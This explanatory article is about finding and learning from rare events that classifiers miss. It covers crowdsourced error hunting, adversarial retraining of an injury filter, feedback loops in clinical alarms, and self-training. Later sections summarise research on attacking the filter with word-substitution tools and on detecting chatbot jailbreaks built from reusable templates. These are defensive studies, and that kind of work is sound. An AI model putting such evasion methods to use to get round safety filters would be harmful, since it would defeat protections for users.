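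An interval slightly longer than ε could be almost anywhere. About 1/ε such intervals fit side by side, and a "harmless" label rules out only the one it falls in, so in the worst case the algorithm has to test nearly all of them to find the first event. Keeping the whole version space doesn't help, because until then every unlabelled case lies in some interval that is still possible. Once the algorithm has found an event, one end of the interval must lie to the left of it and the other to the right, so binary search can find each end, halving the remaining range with every label.

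If type B filled a single interval, it would cover 20 cases in a million, and the algorithm might need about 50,000 labels to find a case inside it. Starting from one known type B event, it could locate both ends to within a tenth of the interval's length with at most 38 more labels. Real fraud doesn't lie neatly on a line, so the actual reduction in labels would be smaller, but the calculation shows why the first example of a type is much more useful than the hundredth.

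The full theorem covers a more general kind of search. The algorithm submits all the classifiers it is still considering, and the searcher returns a case that they all get wrong or reports that no such case exists. If the events fill k separate intervals, the algorithm needs at most about k + log₂(1/ε) searches. The bound includes k because finding an event in one interval doesn't reveal where the other intervals are. Similarly, finding a type B event doesn't help locate type C.

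The theorem also assumes that the searcher always finds a mistake if there is one. Real analysts can miss mistakes, so when they find nothing, there may be no mistake, or they may have looked in the wrong place.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

In Beat the Machine, Attenberg and colleagues asked online workers to find web pages that would fool two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. To reward the most useful searches, the researchers paid one cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong, as judged by other people they trusted.

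The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately, workers submitted mainly false alarms (harmless pages that the classifier had flagged), because these were much easier to find. Some submitted random addresses and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers then made finding false alarms and finding misses separate tasks. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so that a harmful page it had confidently called harmless earned far more than a borderline one.

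For comparison, student interns checked a random sample of pages spread evenly across the range of scores. Sampling this way is standard practice and finds more errors than a plain random sample.

| | Errors among pages that interns checked | Errors among pages that workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | Over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

These percentages understate the effort the game takes, because finding a page takes longer than checking one. The kind of error matters more than the rate. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had classified as harmless with 100% confidence, while most of the errors that interns found were near misses.

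The errors that workers found in the game also followed patterns. When Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on some of them, it classified others quite accurately. That model did poorly on the interns' errors, and a model trained on the interns' errors did poorly on the workers', so the two methods were finding different weaknesses. The researchers didn't establish whether retraining the original classifiers on these errors would improve them.

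### Starting from the cases already found

Once a team has a few examples of a rare event, it can search automatically for similar ones. AnchorAL (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) does this before each round of active learning. It picks ten labelled examples of each class, called anchors, and retrieves the 50 unlabelled texts most similar to each anchor. Uncertainty sampling then chooses 25 texts to label from this small pool instead of the whole collection.

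The choice of anchors matters for rare types. The algorithm favours examples unlike the anchors it has already picked. If the labelled set contained 171 type A events and four of type B, ten anchors picked at random would probably include none of type B, whereas ten picked for diversity would be more likely to include one.

Lesci and Vlachos compared AnchorAL with two other ways of shrinking the pool. One takes a random subset. The other, SEALS, keeps the neighbours of every labelled text, so its pool grows with each round. The researchers gave each run six hours. They scored the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall, on the rare classes, and added it up over the course of learning, so the totals can exceed 100. These are the median results for one language model with uncertainty sampling:

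| Task | Basis of comparison | AnchorAL | Random subset | SEALS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural products | Equal time | 78.1 | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| Agricultural products | Equal labels | 64.9 | 54.3 | 63.7 |
| Four product topics | Equal time | 77.9 | 74.7 | 69.2 |
| Four product topics | Equal labels | 65.3 | 65.0 | 67.8 |
| Toxic comments | Equal time | 119.0 | 107.4 | 100.6 |
| Toxic comments | Equal labels | 99.0 | 94.6 | 97.6 |
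| Business news | Equal time and labels | 118.2 | 118.0 | 120.8 |

Much of AnchorAL's lead over SEALS comes from speed. AnchorAL took about four minutes to choose texts for the agriculture task, compared with 85 for SEALS, so it collected more labels. With the same number of labels, the two score similarly, and SEALS is slightly ahead on two of the four tasks. The anchors clearly matter, because when Lesci and Vlachos turned them off and changed nothing else, the score on the agriculture task fell from 73.5 to 33.6.

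The runs started with five examples of each rare class, which someone had to find beforehand. Lesci and Vlachos counted how many rare examples each method found, but not how many different kinds. They argue that varied anchors help to uncover new clusters. That is plausible for clusters near a known one, but a new kind of rare event that looks nothing like the known kinds would be no closer to the anchors than any harmless case.

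Hartford and colleagues need even less to start with. Their algorithm looks for rare senses of words, such as "bass" meaning the fish, by searching near a single example sentence from a dictionary. The example doesn't have to come from the team's own data, so a bank could similarly start from another bank's description of a new fraud. But the algorithm also stops searching for a sense once it estimates with high confidence that the sense is rarer than a chosen threshold. That rule saves money when rare senses don't matter, but it would be the wrong one for a rare event that does.

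### An injury filter retrained on the failures people found

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of retraining on cases found this way. The researchers trained a filter to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. Contractors then wrote passages that described an injury but got past the filter. The researchers retrained the filter on these passages, on automatic paraphrases of them, and on passages that contractors wrote with the help of a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. By the end, the failures found and their paraphrases made up about 11% of the training set, which stayed the same size throughout.

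| | Original filter | Retrained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a new failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a new failure, without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless ordinary passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The doubling is unlikely to be chance, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap either with the tool (12–14 and 24–29 minutes) or without it (16–24 and 31–67 minutes). Failures that people found in the retrained filter also tended to occur in the earlier versions. Most were therefore old weaknesses that retraining hadn't fixed, not new ones it had caused. This is encouraging for anyone worried that error-driven retraining does as much harm as good.

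The contractors' test of the final filter is much weaker evidence about failures that nobody found. The contractors used the same tool that had produced some of the filter's training data, so the filter may partly have learned to recognise that style of attack. Their examples also tended to be borderline. When the researchers attacked the filter themselves with different tactics, they found more blatant failures that described injuries directly.

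The results on ordinary passages don't settle the question either. There were two misses before retraining and two after, so there is no sign that retraining made ordinary failures rarer, but with so few misses the test could hardly have detected an improvement. A type that accounted for one injury in 1,000 would have appeared only two or three times in the test. The filter also had an advantage that most detectors lack, because it could reject a quarter of all harmless passages without noticeably reducing the quality of the stories. At that rate, the hypothetical detector would raise about 250,000 false alarms a day.

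### Mining the logs of driving fleets

Carmakers can search for rare cases on a much larger scale because their cars record so much. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla dealt with stop signs that were partly hidden, for example by a branch. Engineers used the images they already had to train a model to detect such signs, then sent it to customers' cars to collect similar images. They retrained the main system on the tens of thousands of new examples they received. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported that Tesla later ran 221 hand-written triggers in its cars, each designed to detect a situation that engineers wanted more data on.

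This method efficiently turns a few known failures into a large training set. It works only for failures that somebody has already noticed, and it retrieves only images that the search model recognises. Both models could miss a sign hidden in an unfamiliar way.

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) describes a way to find rare objects without specifying in advance what they are. The method uses the features that a detector computes for each object to estimate how common similar objects are. People labelled the rarest objects, and software labelled the rest. Adding human labels for 3% of the remaining data improved detection of rare objects by 31% compared with relying on the software alone.

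Jiang and colleagues also explain why uncertainty is a poor guide to finding rare objects. A detector can be uncertain about an object because its training data contained few like it, or because the object is far away and half hidden. More training data helps with unfamiliar objects but not with ones that nobody could make out. They measured disagreement among five detectors, then discarded distant objects and those with few laser readings. The remaining objects included a much higher proportion of rare ones.

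However, their main method can only rate objects that the detector finds. If the detector misses a strange vehicle entirely, there are no features to compare. *VLMine* (2024) avoids this problem by using a separate model, trained on images and text, to describe each camera image in keywords, and then looking for uncommon keywords. It also points out that the earlier work counted large vehicles and short pedestrians as the rare cases. The earlier evaluation therefore covered kinds of rarity that the researchers could specify in advance.

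Even a well-known failure can be hard to fix. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes another violation later that month. Waymo said its performance had improved and it had worked with the school district to collect data on the buses' light patterns. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the US road safety regulator has since begun investigating whether the update worked, because most of the incidents came after it. The cause isn't yet clear and may be unrelated to training data.

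### Do people find only what they can imagine?

The strongest objection to all these searches may be that they depend on somebody's idea of what to look for. People look for frauds they have heard of and insults they know. The resulting classifier could be excellent on every type of case its makers thought of but no better than before on the rest.

Ziegler and colleagues' experience supports this, since the researchers found failures that the contractors hadn't. Attenberg and Provost add that the bias can spread to the test set. Teams often use keyword filters to make rare pages easier to find. If they build their test data with the same filters, it will lack the same types of page as the training data, and the classifier will seem to have no gap.

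One way to find these cases is to use more people and reward them for surprising finds. The workers in Beat the Machine had no special training, yet they found whole areas of hate speech that the classifier missed. Rare forms of hate speech can be hard to anticipate. Attenberg and colleagues mention real examples directed at dwarves and data miners.

Another approach is to use the model's own decisions to choose where to search. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* approximates a model's confident decisions with simple rules, shows workers one rule at a time, and asks them to find a case that contradicts it. Workers still have to think of an example, but they no longer choose which part of the model to test.

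*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to find a model's confident errors without anyone having to imagine them first. An algorithm divides the cases that the model classified confidently into groups with similar features and scores, and a person checks one case from each group. The algorithm then directs more checks to the groups where errors have turned up, while still trying the others occasionally. In the paper's example, a model trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats confidently labels white dogs as cats. These errors all fall in one part of the data, so finding one leads to the others.

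This works only if mistakes are clustered and the features separate the clusters. It also requires finding a first mistake, which is difficult when events are rare. Suppose the hypothetical team divides its 999,000 unflagged cases into 1,000 equal groups, and all 16 missed type B events fall in one of them. Checking one case from each group gives a 1.6% chance of finding a type B event, the same as 1,000 random checks. The benefit comes after the first find, when about one check in 62 within that group will find another, compared with one in 62,000 across all unflagged cases.

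The replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it. They are most convincing for type B, where one lucky find or tip can lead to many more. For type C, with a single event a month, there may be no cluster to find, and the first example will probably have to come from a victim or another organisation. A team also can't treat an unsuccessful search as proof that its detector misses nothing, because it doesn't know how likely the search was to reach any given event. It does know this for uniform random checks, so they are worth keeping even where searching finds far more.

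## Labelling the collected cases when people and outcomes give wrong labels

After a team finds an apparent mistake, it has to determine the correct label, usually from a person's judgement or from later events, such as a cardholder disputing a payment. Both sources are sometimes wrong, and their errors do much more damage in a collection of mistakes than in an ordinary training set.

Suppose the team behind the hypothetical detector eventually gets a label for every case, but 0.1% of harmless cases are wrongly labelled as events, perhaps because customers forget a purchase and report it as fraud. The detector leaves 998,975 harmless cases unflagged each day, so about 1,000 of them will look like misses. It misses 25 real events a day, so about 2% of the apparent misses are real. For type C, there would be about 30,000 false misses for each real one.

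Only one label in 1,000 is wrong in the full dataset, but wrong labels are far more common among the apparent misses because these are the unflagged cases where the label and the detector disagree. The detector is wrong about one unflagged case in 40,000 and the label about one in 1,000, so when they disagree, the label is about 40 times as likely to be wrong. A better detector increases the proportion of wrong labels among the apparent misses, because real misses become rarer while false ones stay as common. Giving the collected mistakes extra weight in training also gives the wrong labels extra weight.

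The opposite labelling error can occur when an analyst fails to recognise a type B event among the alerts and records it as a false alarm. The next model then learns to give similar events lower scores. Because the detector flags only four type B events a day, one such error removes a quarter of the day's confirmed examples and adds a counterexample.

### What a second review costs and buys

One remedy is to have people check the apparent misses before training on them. Suppose each reviewer mistakes 5% of harmless cases for events and recognises 90% of type A events, but only half of type B events, which are less familiar. Suppose also that reviewers err independently and that a senior expert always settles their disagreements correctly.

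| Procedure | Reviews a day | False misses left | Type A misses kept (of 9) | Type B misses kept (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 999 | 9 | 16 |
| One reviewer checks everything | 1,024 | 50 | 8 | 8 |
| A second reviewer rechecks what the first confirmed | 1,090 | 2 or 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Two reviewers check everything and the expert settles disagreements | 2,153 | 2 or 3 | 9 | 12 |

Rechecking the confirmed cases adds only 66 reviews and removes nearly all the remaining false misses. But it also discards three quarters of the type B misses, because both reviewers have to recognise an event for it to be kept. The last procedure needs about twice as many reviews and keeps three times as many type B misses. Each additional real miss takes about 110 extra reviews, far fewer than the 40,000 random checks needed to find one.

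Real reviewers and experts are less dependable than this. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), four researchers labelled 200 tweets by the attitude each expressed to government measures. Although they had written the labelling guidelines themselves, all four agreed on only slightly more than half of the tweets. They resolved the rest with a program that estimates how reliable each person is, then went over the results together. The 200 labels took 800 judgements and a further discussion. Fraud should be easier to settle than opinion, since an investigator can call the cardholder.

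### Alarms that prevent the event they predict

Further review doesn't help when the outcome itself is misleading. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the record looks the same as one from a false alarm.

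Suppose the hypothetical detector monitors hospital patients, and an event is a patient who will deteriorate without treatment. The detector flags a patient when it estimates the risk at more than 10%. As before, it flags 1,000 patients a day, and 175 of them are real events. Staff treat everyone flagged and nobody else, and treatment prevents 80% of deteriorations. The team then retrains the detector on the latest outcomes alone.

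| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would deteriorate without treatment | 175 | 175 |
| Alarms | 1,000 | 0 |
| Deteriorate | 35 | 175 |
| Risk that the next model learns | 3.5% | 17.5% |

After round 1, the log contains 965 false alarms instead of 825. The retrained model estimates the risk at 3.5% and raises no alarms in round 2, so 140 more patients deteriorate. Retraining on round 2 restores the correct estimate, and the alarms return. If the team also keeps an equal amount of pre-alarm data, the estimate after round 1 is 10.5% and the alarms continue, but after another round the estimate falls to 8.2% and the alarms stop.

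A team that always checks the 1,000 highest scores has some protection, because even 3.5% is far above the risk of the unflagged patients. But retraining can still change how patients rank. If one type of patient has a 20% risk that treatment cuts to 1%, and another has a 5% risk that treatment doesn't affect, the retrained model will rank the second type higher. The team is therefore most likely to lose the alarms that help patients most. If the treatable type is also rare, the team will have few older records to offset the new ones.

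Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare the problem to flu vaccination. After widespread vaccination the risk of flu looks low, which could naively suggest that nobody needs the vaccine. They also analyse repeated retraining on the latest outcomes. If a small rise in a patient's score leads to a larger fall in the actual risk, the scores can swing between two values indefinitely, much as in the example. If the response is weaker, the scores can settle at a value that already includes the effect of treatment.

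A risk score that settles isn't necessarily better for the patient. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score might settle at 30%, prompting milder treatment than the patient needs.

Treatment in the two-round example is unusually effective. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated much smaller effects using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They divided the records into ten periods and trained a model to predict deaths. Before each retraining, they changed some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if the alarm had saved those patients. They adjusted the threshold to keep recall at 90%.

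In a simulation where alarms averted only 5% of the deaths they predicted, one retraining raised the share of survivors who set off an alarm from 56% to 73% and lowered AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk. Averted deaths may not explain the whole decline, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly classified as safe would die of neglect.

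An alarm can also spoil the training data for a different model. Vaid and colleagues simulated an alarm for kidney injury, then trained a new model to predict deaths, 404 of which were linked to such injuries. When half of the correct kidney alarms prevented the injury, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the training data. The share of survivors who set off the new model's alarm rose from 37% to 46%, while its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. Its developers might not know that the kidney alarm had affected their data.

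This problem mostly doesn't affect models that detect an existing condition, because treatment can't change a past diagnosis. Where possible, a team should therefore label what was present when the alarm sounded, not the harm that followed. For example, a security team could record whether an intruder got in, whether or not the intruder then stole anything.

Even then, staff decisions can affect the label. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) studies a sepsis warning system in New York hospitals. It uses a standard US definition of sepsis, which requires both organ dysfunction and an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order a culture, that order can help the case meet the definition and make the alarm appear correct. If a patient has unusual symptoms and no alarm sounds, doctors might not order a culture, and the records will then show no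 sepsis.

### False alarms that come true

Acting on a prediction can also cause the predicted outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients whose chance of survival a model puts at 10% or more. The model estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model puts their chance at zero. If ECMO improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would have no data to show it.

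Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this kind of loop with records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. They assumed that any patient the model wrongly predicted would die would receive palliative care and die as a result. Each false alarm therefore entered the next training set as a death.

The models initially raised false alarms for 20% of survivors. After every update, the researchers reset the threshold to keep that rate on the collected data. But more and more survivors in those data were wrongly labelled as deaths, so the true false-alarm rate kept rising. In a test with logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, AUC remained stable because the ranking of patients barely changed. A team that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem. The researchers suggest watching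 for a jump in recall on new data after deployment, since apparent improvement may mean that the predictions are self-fulfilling.

Models that learned only from recent data deteriorated fastest. One of the worst schedules was to retrain each year on the previous year's patients, which earlier research had recommended for adapting to change. Models deteriorated more slowly when the original training data was kept or when doctors followed the model less often.

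A follow-up by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, added data on incomes and credit risk and gave more specific advice. It assumed the worst case, in which every false alarm comes true, so it shows how bad the damage could get but not how common it is.

The researchers advise against choosing a threshold only to maximise initial performance. In the intensive-care data, the threshold with the best initial F1 score gave false alarms for 19% of survivors. A threshold that gave false alarms for 9% produced a better AUC on average from 2003 onwards. They recommend setting a minimum acceptable performance, simulating several updates with each threshold that meets it, and choosing the one with the best average result. If there is too little data for these simulations, they recommend the acceptable threshold with the fewest false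 alarms.

The rate has to be far lower when events are rare. The hypothetical detector flags only 0.08% of harmless cases, but if all 825 false alarms entered the records as events, they would outnumber the real events four to one. A stricter threshold would also reduce coverage, starting with low-scoring types such as type B, but the study didn't measure this loss.

The follow-up favours simple models. With false alarms at 20%, logistic regression held up much better than a neural network with four hidden layers, which was flexible enough to memorise the wrong labels. At 10%, there was no clear difference. Standard techniques that discourage memorisation helped the network considerably. But a model that can't memorise a few wrong labels may also have difficulty learning a few correct ones, so following this advice could reduce coverage of rare types, which the follow-up didn't test.

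Update frequency made no significant difference when each update used all the data collected so far. When updates excluded older data, frequent updates did more damage because the wrong labels made up a larger share of the remaining data.

Automatic label cleaning was disappointing. On the credit data, three methods for finding wrong labels did no better than chance at finding those caused by false alarms. On the intensive-care data, the best approach was to drop every new case the model had flagged. A team with one-sided feedback can't do that, because all its confirmed events are flagged cases.

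Correcting labels by hand looks more promising. In the simulation, correcting a random half of the false deaths preserved performance better than tightening the threshold until the model produced half as many. But experts can correct a label only if they can determine the right one afterwards, which is rarely possible for a patient who has already died.

### Reviewers who see the model's suggestion

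The model may also influence reviewers. Many labelling tools show the model's answer and ask a person to confirm or change it, which saves time but may lead people to accept its mistakes.

Beck and colleagues tested this with 21 students, who labelled tweets using the same four categories as the experts. One group worked without suggestions. A second saw suggestions from a model trained on the experts' labels, and a third saw suggestions from a model that also learned from each student's answers as they worked. Each student's 200 tweets included 60 that the experts had labelled.

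| Suggestions | Students' accuracy on the experts' tweets | Agreement between students (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 0.48 |
| From a fixed model | 91% | 0.78 |
| From a model that kept learning | 83% | 0.65 |

The suggestions clearly influenced the students for the better. But the suggestions for these 60 tweets were right 97% of the time in one group and 94% in the other, so this test provides very little evidence about how people respond to wrong ones. The model was only 68% accurate on expert-labelled tweets held back from its training.

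Students who saw the fixed model's suggestions accepted 73% of them in the first round and 72% in the second. The researchers concluded that the students remained critical, which seems fair for the group as a whole. One student in the third group spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion, so the researchers discarded that student's labels. The experiment only partly supports the common claim that people accept whatever a model suggests.

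Rare events are a much harder test of people's attention. When the hypothetical detector suggests "harmless", it is right 39,999 times in 40,000. A reviewer who always agreed would almost always be right but never find a miss. Reviewers of an audit sample should therefore not see the model's score. The team can also mix in known events of each type, much as Beck and colleagues did with expert-labelled tweets, to measure how many the reviewers recognise.

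For hospitals, Adam and colleagues (2022) recommend recording a doctor's opinion before the doctor sees the prediction and again immediately afterwards. Doing this for every patient would disrupt care, so they suggest using a random sample.

### Estimating what would have happened without the alarm

Blind review can't show what would have happened to a treated patient if no alarm had sounded. At a minimum, the hospital needs to record what staff did after the alarm. Vaid and colleagues call for this to start immediately, because otherwise nobody can later separate the affected records from the rest. The team can then mark a treated patient who didn't deteriorate as "unknown" instead of "false alarm".

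Recording the action doesn't fully solve the problem. Vaid and colleagues tried dropping the patients whose treatment had followed an alarm and, separately, marking those patients in the model's input. In the retraining simulation, these remedies mostly restored one measure of performance but not the false-alarm rate. Dropping patients also makes events even rarer in the training data.

Another option is to correct the estimate for the effect of treatment. In the two-round example, a clinical trial might show that treatment prevents 80% of deteriorations. The 3.5% of flagged patients who deteriorated would then be a fifth of the number who would have done so without treatment, which gives the correct risk of 17.5%. But suppose a rare type of patient has the same untreated risk, and treatment prevents 95% of their deteriorations. Only 0.9% of them would deteriorate, and the correction would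 raise their estimated risk to just 4.4%, which is still too low to trigger the alarm.

More elaborate causal models have similar difficulties. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) notes that ordinary prediction models often get the direction of a treatment's effect wrong, as with drugs for high blood pressure. Fixing the effect at its causal value corrects the direction but makes the predictions less accurate. The paper proposes one model for the patient's initial risk and another for later changes in treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues add that causal models built from ordinary hospital records rely on strong assumptions about unrecorded factors.

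The most direct solution is to withhold the score from a random group and train the next model on their outcomes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best size for such a group for a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. It was roughly 10,000 out of about 400,000 pregnancies over five years. Those women would still receive ordinary care, but on the paper's figures, the group might have about 15 to 30 more cases of pre-eclampsia than it would with the score.

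Studying only patients who had a score but no treatment isn't enough, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that holding out a group of patients from scoring can be more ethical, since everybody eventually gets a less accurate score otherwise. They accept that this doesn't work where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable.

The argument is persuasive for pre-eclampsia, where the score makes a modest difference to each woman. It's much weaker for the hospital version of the hypothetical detector, where holding out 2.5% of patients for a year would allow nearly 1,300 preventable deteriorations. More effective alarms distort their own labels more, and withholding them does more harm.

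A smaller experiment could establish whether the alarm changes outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing what happens. By their formula, detecting a fall in risk from 17.5% to 3.5% takes about 37 patients in each group. If the alarm prevented only 5% of deteriorations, the test would need about 14,200 patients in each group, and about 124 preventable deteriorations would occur in the group without alarms. With either group size, the test would detect the effect only about half the time. Vaid and colleagues' simulation suggests that even a 5% reduction in deteriorations could damage a retrained model.

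A hospital can also compare whole wards or sites with and without the alarm, but Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) notes that pausing the intervention temporarily also allows an unbiased evaluation. Where a trial has already taken place, the paper shows that a team can choose the better model more reliably by reweighting the data to include treated patients than by using the untreated group alone.

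Some hospitals can't withhold alarms. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, reports growing use of substitutes, including labels produced with the help of a language model, with experts checking the discrepancies.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) instead uses the alert threshold, even when the model or the threshold changes over time. Patients who score just above the threshold are otherwise similar to those just below it, but only the higher-scoring group triggers an alarm, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the alarm's effect. This method doesn't require withholding any alarms. But the comparison is most informative about patients near the threshold, where there may be hardly any patients of a rare type.

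## Letting the model label its own training data

Human labeling is slow and expensive, so people never label most of the cases a classifier processes. In self-training, the classifier labels new cases itself, and the team trains the next version as if those labels were correct. Many teams do this without calling it self-training. The card-fraud systems described earlier, for example, record a payment as genuine if the classifier doesn't flag it and the cardholder doesn't dispute it.

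The process starts with a classifier trained on human labels, which scores a batch of new cases. If it assigns a category a probability at or above a confidence threshold, such as 95%, the case gets that category as its label (a self-label, or pseudo-label). The team adds these cases to the training set, leaves out the rest, and trains a new version, which labels the next batch.

The threshold is used because confident answers are more likely to be right. However, when events are rare, a single threshold admits harmless labels much more easily than event labels. Only 0.02% of the hypothetical detector's cases are events. If the detector gives a missed type B event a 1% chance of being an event, that is 50 times the average, but it still gives the case a 99% chance of being harmless, so the case enters the training set with the wrong label. To enter with the right label, the case would need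 a score of 95%, but the cases the detector flags average only 17.5% if its scores are accurate.

### How self-training can erase a type

A simplified calculation shows how this can affect type B. Suppose the team labels every flagged case "event" and every unflagged case "harmless". Suppose also that the learning algorithm is flexible enough to tell the types apart, and that the new version gives every case of a type the label that most cases of that type received.

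| | Self-label "event" | Self-label "harmless" | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 171 | 9 | 95% | 100% |
| Type B | 4 | 16 | 20% | 0% |
| A and B together | 175 | 25 | 87.5% | 90% |

The new version catches all 180 type A events and no type B events, so overall recall rises to 90%. Precision also rises, to 100%, if the 825 false alarms are scattered among kinds of harmless case that the detector usually labels correctly, because the majority label for each kind is then "harmless". Another round of self-training changes nothing, because the new version already labels every type A event "event" and every type B event "harmless".

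In this calculation, recall rises to 100% for any type that starts above 50% and falls to zero for any type that starts below it, so types that start at 55% and 45% end up at opposite extremes. Type B's recall would still fall if analysts checked the flagged cases. They would confirm four events a day, but the 16 missed events would enter the training set labeled harmless.

The most important assumption is that the algorithm treats type B as a separate group. If it can't distinguish type B from type A, it gives both types the label that most of them have. In that case, 175 of the 200 events are labeled correctly, and the new version catches all 200. Self-training can help in this way because labels from familiar events carry over to unfamiliar ones that resemble them. But if the algorithm groups type B with harmless cases, the outcome is worse than the table suggests. Suppose the group includes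 20 harmless cases a day, none of which the detector flags. Even if the detector caught 18 of the 20 type B events, only 18 of the 40 cases in the group would be labeled "event", and recall on type B would still fall to zero.

The calculation also assumes that the new version adopts the majority label, but many algorithms estimate a probability instead. Such an algorithm might score every type B event at about 20%, because a fifth of them were labelled "event", while ordinary harmless cases would score under 0.1%. If the team still flagged the 1,000 highest-scoring cases, all 20 type B events could be among them, unless too many harmless cases scored above 20%. Retraining on the same self-labels can therefore make a classifier miss a rare type entirely or catch all of it, depending on how the algorithm generalises from them.

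### A jailbreak detector that retrained itself every week

The best evidence that self-training can work comes from detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) put together a dataset, dated between February and December 2023, of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from real conversations. They built 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 reusable templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked, picking popular or fast-rising templates most often. They took the other 900 from online forums and checked them by hand. Almost every jailbreak had a different harmful request, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the requests.

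The researchers trained a small language model on the first month of prompts, using human labels. Each week, the current version labelled all of that week's prompts, and the researchers trained a new version on everything collected so far. They compared this with a detector they never retrained and one they retrained every week on the true labels.

| | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 0.1% false alarms |
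|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly retraining on self-labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly retraining on true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter false-alarm rate, self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4.2% to 0.3% without new human labels. It did as well as having a person label every prompt. In the last month, when the original detector was most out of date, recall was 99.7% with self-training and 94.5% without retraining. Retraining monthly instead of weekly gave the same result.

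Piet and colleagues attribute this success to slow drift. New jailbreaks were similar enough to older ones that the current version usually recognised them, so its self-labels were almost identical to the true ones. In the calculation above, this corresponds to new types starting well above 50% and self-training closing the remaining gap.

The conditions were much easier than the hypothetical detector's. About one prompt in six was a jailbreak. With that mix, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 20 false alarms for nearly 3,900 detections, so almost every "jailbreak" label the model assigns is correct. The same rates in the hypothetical detector's traffic would produce 1,000 false alarms for 199 detections, and five in six "event" labels would be wrong. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and didn't try to evade it.

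The paper doesn't give recall for each template. The 0.3% of jailbreaks missed over nine months come to roughly ten prompts, which could include every use of a rare template. The result is strong evidence about overall recall but provides little evidence about the rarest jailbreaks.

### Small changes that made it fail

The researchers varied the procedure to find its limits. These are the results at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

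| Procedure | No retraining | Self-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of human labels, weekly retraining on all prompts | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of human labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of human labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One week of human labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| One month of human labels, retraining on the most uncertain half of prompts | 98.0% | 97.8% | Not reported |
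| One month of human labels, retraining on the most uncertain tenth | 98.0% | 96.8% | Not reported |
| One month of human labels, retraining only the model's final layers | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In every row except the top one, self-training did worse than leaving the detector alone. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the researchers ran each variation only once and the 98.0% for the original detector has a margin of error of two percentage points. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the detector with a one-week start still benefited from weekly self-training, with recall of 97.3% against 95.5% without it. The drop from 99.8% is harder to attribute to chance, especially because true labels kept recall near 99.8% wherever the researchers tried them. The wrong self-labels must have caused most of the damage.

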